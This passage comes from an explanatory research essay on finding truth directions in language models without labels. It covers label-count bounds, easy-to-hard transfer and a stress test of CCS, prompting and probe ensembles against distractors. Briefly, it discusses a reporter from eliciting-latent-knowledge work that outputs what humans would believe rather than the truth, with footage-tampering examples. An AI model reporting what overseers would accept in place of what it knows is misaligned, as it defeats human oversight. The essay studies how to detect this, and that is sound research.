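The number of candidates has little effect on how many labels are needed. Going from 2 candidates to 1,000 raises the number of labels by a factor of about 2.5, while going from rivals like Alice, who is wrong half the time, to rivals that are wrong on one question in a hundred raises it by a factor of 65 or more. It therefore takes many more labels to rule out a common belief that is nearly always correct than a large collection of random words.

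The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. If people are right 90% of the time, with independent errors, each label carries at most about 0.53 bits, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes at least 19 labels instead of 10. Errors are more harmful when they follow a shared misconception. If people label "goldfish forget everything within seconds" as true, a method that discards every candidate that contradicts a label will discard the truth and keep common belief.

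### Asking where the candidates disagree

An experimenter can run all the candidates on unlabelled questions, see where their answers differ, and get labels for only those questions. Telling apart two candidates that differ on 1% of questions can take up to 459 labels if the questions are chosen at random, but only one if it is for a question where they differ.

The four-question example shows the same thing on a small scale. Here are the truth, Alice's opinions and the reversal of each.

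| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice, reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Labels on Q1 ("Are cats mammals?") and Q4 ("Is the Sun smaller than the Earth?") rule out the reversals of the truth and of Alice's opinions, but they can't separate the truth from Alice's opinions because she answers both questions correctly. A label on Q2 can, because she thinks that 22+59=237. The Q2 label alone leaves the truth and the reversal of Alice's opinions, and adding the Q1 label leaves only the truth. Picking out one of these four candidates takes at least two labels.

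The number of labels this strategy needs depends on how the candidates differ. If there is always a question that splits the remaining candidates in half, about log₂ K labels are enough. If each false candidate is wrong about just one question of its own, each label can exclude only one of them, so it takes K − 1 labels to be certain. It never takes more than that, because labeling a question on which the remaining candidates disagree always excludes at least one.

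If any labelling is allowed, n questions have 2ⁿ candidate labellings, and singling out one of them takes all n labels. A label on one question gives no information about the others, since every labelling has a counterpart that differs only on a single unlabelled question. A linear probe in 1,000 dimensions can still produce up to about 2³⁶⁰⁰ labellings of 5,000 questions, so by the counting argument, singling out one could take about 3,600 labels. A few labels can be enough only if something else narrows the candidates first.

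### Do 20 directions need 20 bits?

Roger's estimate of at least 20 bits comes from the 2²⁰ (slightly over a million) ways to include or leave out each of the 20 orthogonal directions.

The estimate is right for finding one particular combination, but we only need the right answers, so we don't have to distinguish combinations that give the same answers. If all combinations gave the same answers up to sign, we would need only one bit to determine the sign.

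Real directions won't agree perfectly. But the first two in Roger's experiment were both more than 90% accurate, so someone satisfied with that accuracy could use either and would need labels only to determine its sign. Someone who wanted higher accuracy would need more labels, but fewer than it takes to identify the exact combination. If one of the million combinations were always right, then by the bound above, labels for 176 randomly chosen questions would exclude, with 99% certainty, every combination that is wrong on more than a tenth of the questions. Thousands of combinations might remain, all at least 90% accurate.

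However, this argument counts only disagreements on questions like those in the dataset.

### Candidates that agree on every checkable question

Two candidates are the truth and "what a person would believe after checking as well as they can". If people correctly answer every question they can check, the candidates agree on all of those questions and differ only on some that people can't check.

No number of labels on checkable questions separates them. Both predict every label correctly, so each label has a probability of 1 under either candidate, and by Bayes' rule

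odds after the labels = odds before the labels × (1/1) = odds before the labels

Someone who was 80% confident that a probe had found the truth would still be 80% confident after a thousand correct labels, at least as far as this rival is concerned. The strategy of asking about disagreements fails as well, because every question on which the candidates disagree is one that nobody can answer. (The experimenter can still discover that two probes disagree there, which is a useful warning that at least one is wrong.)

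ARC described this case in its work on eliciting latent knowledge, which considers training a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about the model's knowledge. One possible reporter translates that knowledge directly. Another predicts what a human would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answer on every example people can label.

Experimenters can narrow the gap by arranging situations that fool other people but not them. For example, they could tamper with some of the cameras so that the footage looks fine, and label the result as a disaster. These labels rule out a probe for what a person watching the footage would believe, since it gets the examples wrong. They don't rule out the most careful human-belief candidates, such as a probe for what the experimenters would believe after their best investigation, because those fit the labels too.

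Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on easy questions with reliable labels, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. More than one feature can fit the easy labels, so the approach relies on training to pick out truth rather than a feature that matches truth on easy questions but not on hard ones. It may be reasonable to expect this, but the evidence has to come from the model and the training procedure, because the easy labels fit both features.

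### A stress test of label-free methods and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested both approaches, separately and together, in February 2026. For each task, a method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a pretrained language model, but not information about which distractors were present or how many answers were correct. They argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are, and they built datasets with three kinds of difficulty.

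| Difficulty | Data | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Salient distractor | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | One of two solutions, picked at random, has a professor's support, extra punctuation or a different tense |
| Salient distractor | Political statements (LIAR) | Political leaning is unrelated to factual correctness |
| Salient distractor | Comments on news sites (Civil Comments) | The prompt asks about one feature, such as sexual content, while another, such as toxicity, is also present |
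| Unbalanced answers | GSM8K | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are correct |
| Unbalanced answers | Sequences of ten computer commands (Ctrl-Z) | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe |
| No right answer | GSM8K mixed with political opinions | The method should be unsure about the opinions |

Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments on questions without a right answer used the 70B version, and those on command sequences used both. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

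The prompting methods included asking without examples, giving examples with random labels, and bootstrapping, in which the model labels examples that then go into its next prompt. The probes included CCS, PCA, untrained random probes, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Prompts and probes given the hard task's correct labels served as ceilings.

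Canavan and colleagues also tried two possible improvements. One was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. The other was to use an ensemble that took a weighted sum of the scores of many probes, in the hope that at least one tracked truth. The ensembles contained either random probes or the leading principal components, 128 or 256 of them.

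Consensus weighting sets the ensemble's weights without labels. It adds one probe at a time, with weight 1 if the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. Easy-to-hard weighting measures each probe's AUC on the number comparisons and gives probe i the weight

exp((AUCᵢ − 0.5)/0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all probes)

A probe with an AUC of 0.9 gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one at chance (AUC 0.5). But if one of 128 probes has an AUC of 0.9 and the others are at chance, the good probe gets only about 30% of the total weight, so the weighting still doesn't clearly choose one candidate.

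### What the distractors did

On the mathematics problems, adding a professor's preferred answer to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than five points, and a change of tense by no more than two. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three distractors to the model, which fits the earlier findings on Alice.

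The political statements were harder. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly answered correctly. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. This was true even of the probe trained only on number comparisons. On the news comments, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual content, even when the prompt asked about sexual content. Here the exception was bootstrapped prompting, and the ensembles failed.

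One can see why number comparisons might not protect a combined probe. Let its score on a hard question be αt + βa, where t is the correct answer and a is the professor's, each 1 or −1. The easy statements mention no professor, so the supervised loss depends only on α. Compare two probes:

| α | β | Score on easy statements | Scores on hard questions | Hard answers follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | ±5 | ±5 | the truth |
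| 5 | 15 | ±5 | ±20 and ±10 | the professor |

Both probes fit the easy labels equally well, and both have a CCS loss close to zero (slightly closer for the probe that follows the professor). So adding the two losses does not make truth identifiable. A penalty on large weights would favour the first probe, which is an argument for combining the methods. But this assumes that the model represents truth along the same direction in number comparisons and in mathematics solutions. If it doesn't, the easy labels give no evidence about either probe on the hard task.

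Again, it matters which questions are labelled. Easy statements that a professor sometimes gets wrong would distinguish the two probes, but an experimenter would add them only after suspecting that a professor's opinion might be a distractor.

### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

The easy-to-hard probe never trains on the command sequences, so imbalance in them does not affect it. On the 70B model, it beat every other method when the data were unbalanced. But on the 8B model, its AUC was 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach with balanced training data. So easy labels can be better or worse than no labels, depending on the model.

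The label-free methods did poorly on the commands even when the two classes were balanced. In a blog post on the study, Canavan and colleagues blame distractors such as answer length. That explanation is doubtful, since the paper's appendix reports that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. The appendix also reports that a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, which could have helped a classifier tell them apart for the wrong reason.

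For questions without a right answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method would give the correct solutions high scores, the incorrect ones low scores, and the opinions something in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G and P are the scores on the mathematics solutions and the political opinions, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. The value approaches 1 if all the opinions get nearly the same score, close to the mathematics average. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

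Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on mathematics, but no method without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, scores on opinions would vary two-thirds as much as scores on mathematics, if the two sets had equal averages.

CCS failed on this dataset as the theory would predict. It separated the mathematics from the politics, which is a yes-or-no distinction like any other. Bootstrapped prompting judged the mathematics well but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

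### How far the study's conclusions reach

Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique reliably performs well on any of the three challenges, and that ensembles and combinations help only sometimes. Cluster normalisation had helped Laurito and colleagues with similar distractors, but it brought no appreciable improvement on the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to equal variance made the results worse.

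The researchers used labels to orient the label-free probes and to choose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Using labels for orientation is a small concession when a probe is highly accurate, since a handful would usually be enough, but a larger one when its accuracy is close to chance, since it then needs many.

Both models date from 2024, and the study left out methods that fine-tune the language model. The researchers describe some of their datasets as unrealistic, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics. In preliminary tests, adding other simple true and false statements to the number comparisons made little difference, but a more varied or better chosen easy set might still do better.

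### Other evidence on easy and hard questions

Number comparisons may have been an unlucky choice for the easy task, since probes trained on "larger than" statements had already failed on "smaller than" statements in 2023. *How High Is 0.6?* shows that wording alone can cause such failures. A classifier that saw only the wording of statements about cities scored 35% on their negations, which is below chance, so a probe that learned the same surface patterns would also tend to reverse its answers on negations.

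The experiments by Poulis and colleagues on four small models are a more direct test, because they vary the difficulty but not the subject. As described earlier, probes trained on lists of two cities worked poorly on lists of five. The researchers think the models use a shortcut on the short lists. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two names, is true whenever both cities are in France, so the model doesn't need to count. A feature for "both cities are in France" and one for "the stated count is correct" agree on all such statements, but not on longer lists. This looks like a small, checkable case where labels on easy examples cannot separate two candidate features.

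Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Even a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three. Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts could be excellent. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations reached an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities, their negations and pairs of facts joined by "and". With an instruction to judge correctness, the average was 1.0, and a probe trained on two operations reached 0.96. So truth directions from somewhat harder tasks worked on easy ones, but someone who has labels only for easy tasks needs transfer from easy to hard.

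Using only easy labels can also lead an experimenter to choose the wrong layer. For simple facts, probes were almost perfect from layer 4, but truth in arithmetic became readable much later. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on single operations still had an AUC of only about 0.65. An experimenter who picked the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy on the easy questions would be reading activations from before the model had computed the answers to the hard ones. Poulis and colleagues caution that their harder statements were also longer, and that they read activations only at the last token.

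*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports more encouraging results for Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It hypothesises that transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. If so, failures on small models would be weak evidence about large ones. Canavan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that probes trained on simple statements can generalise to harder multiple-choice questions. Poulis and colleagues cite it for strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to demanding question sets. These descriptions are compatible, since a probe can do better than chance on hard questions and still lose much of its accuracy.

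Easy labels also added little in EleutherAI's tests of VINC-S. The supervision term helped somewhat, but no more than the term that rewards high variance.

Researchers who train whole models instead of probes have a similar dispute. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), some studies found that models trained on easy data do almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data, while others found that training on hard data gives better results. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure difficulty. Many compare only two groups, easy and hard, and a question that is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. The paper ranks questions using only models' performance on them.

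Label-free probing is meant for questions that are hard in the sense that people can't check the answers. In all of these experiments, however, the researchers had the answers to the hard questions, which they needed to score the probes. A good result shows that a probe carried over from easier checkable questions to harder ones, and it rules out probes that track something other than truth if the two differ on the harder set. It can't rule out a probe that tracks what the people who wrote the answer key believe.
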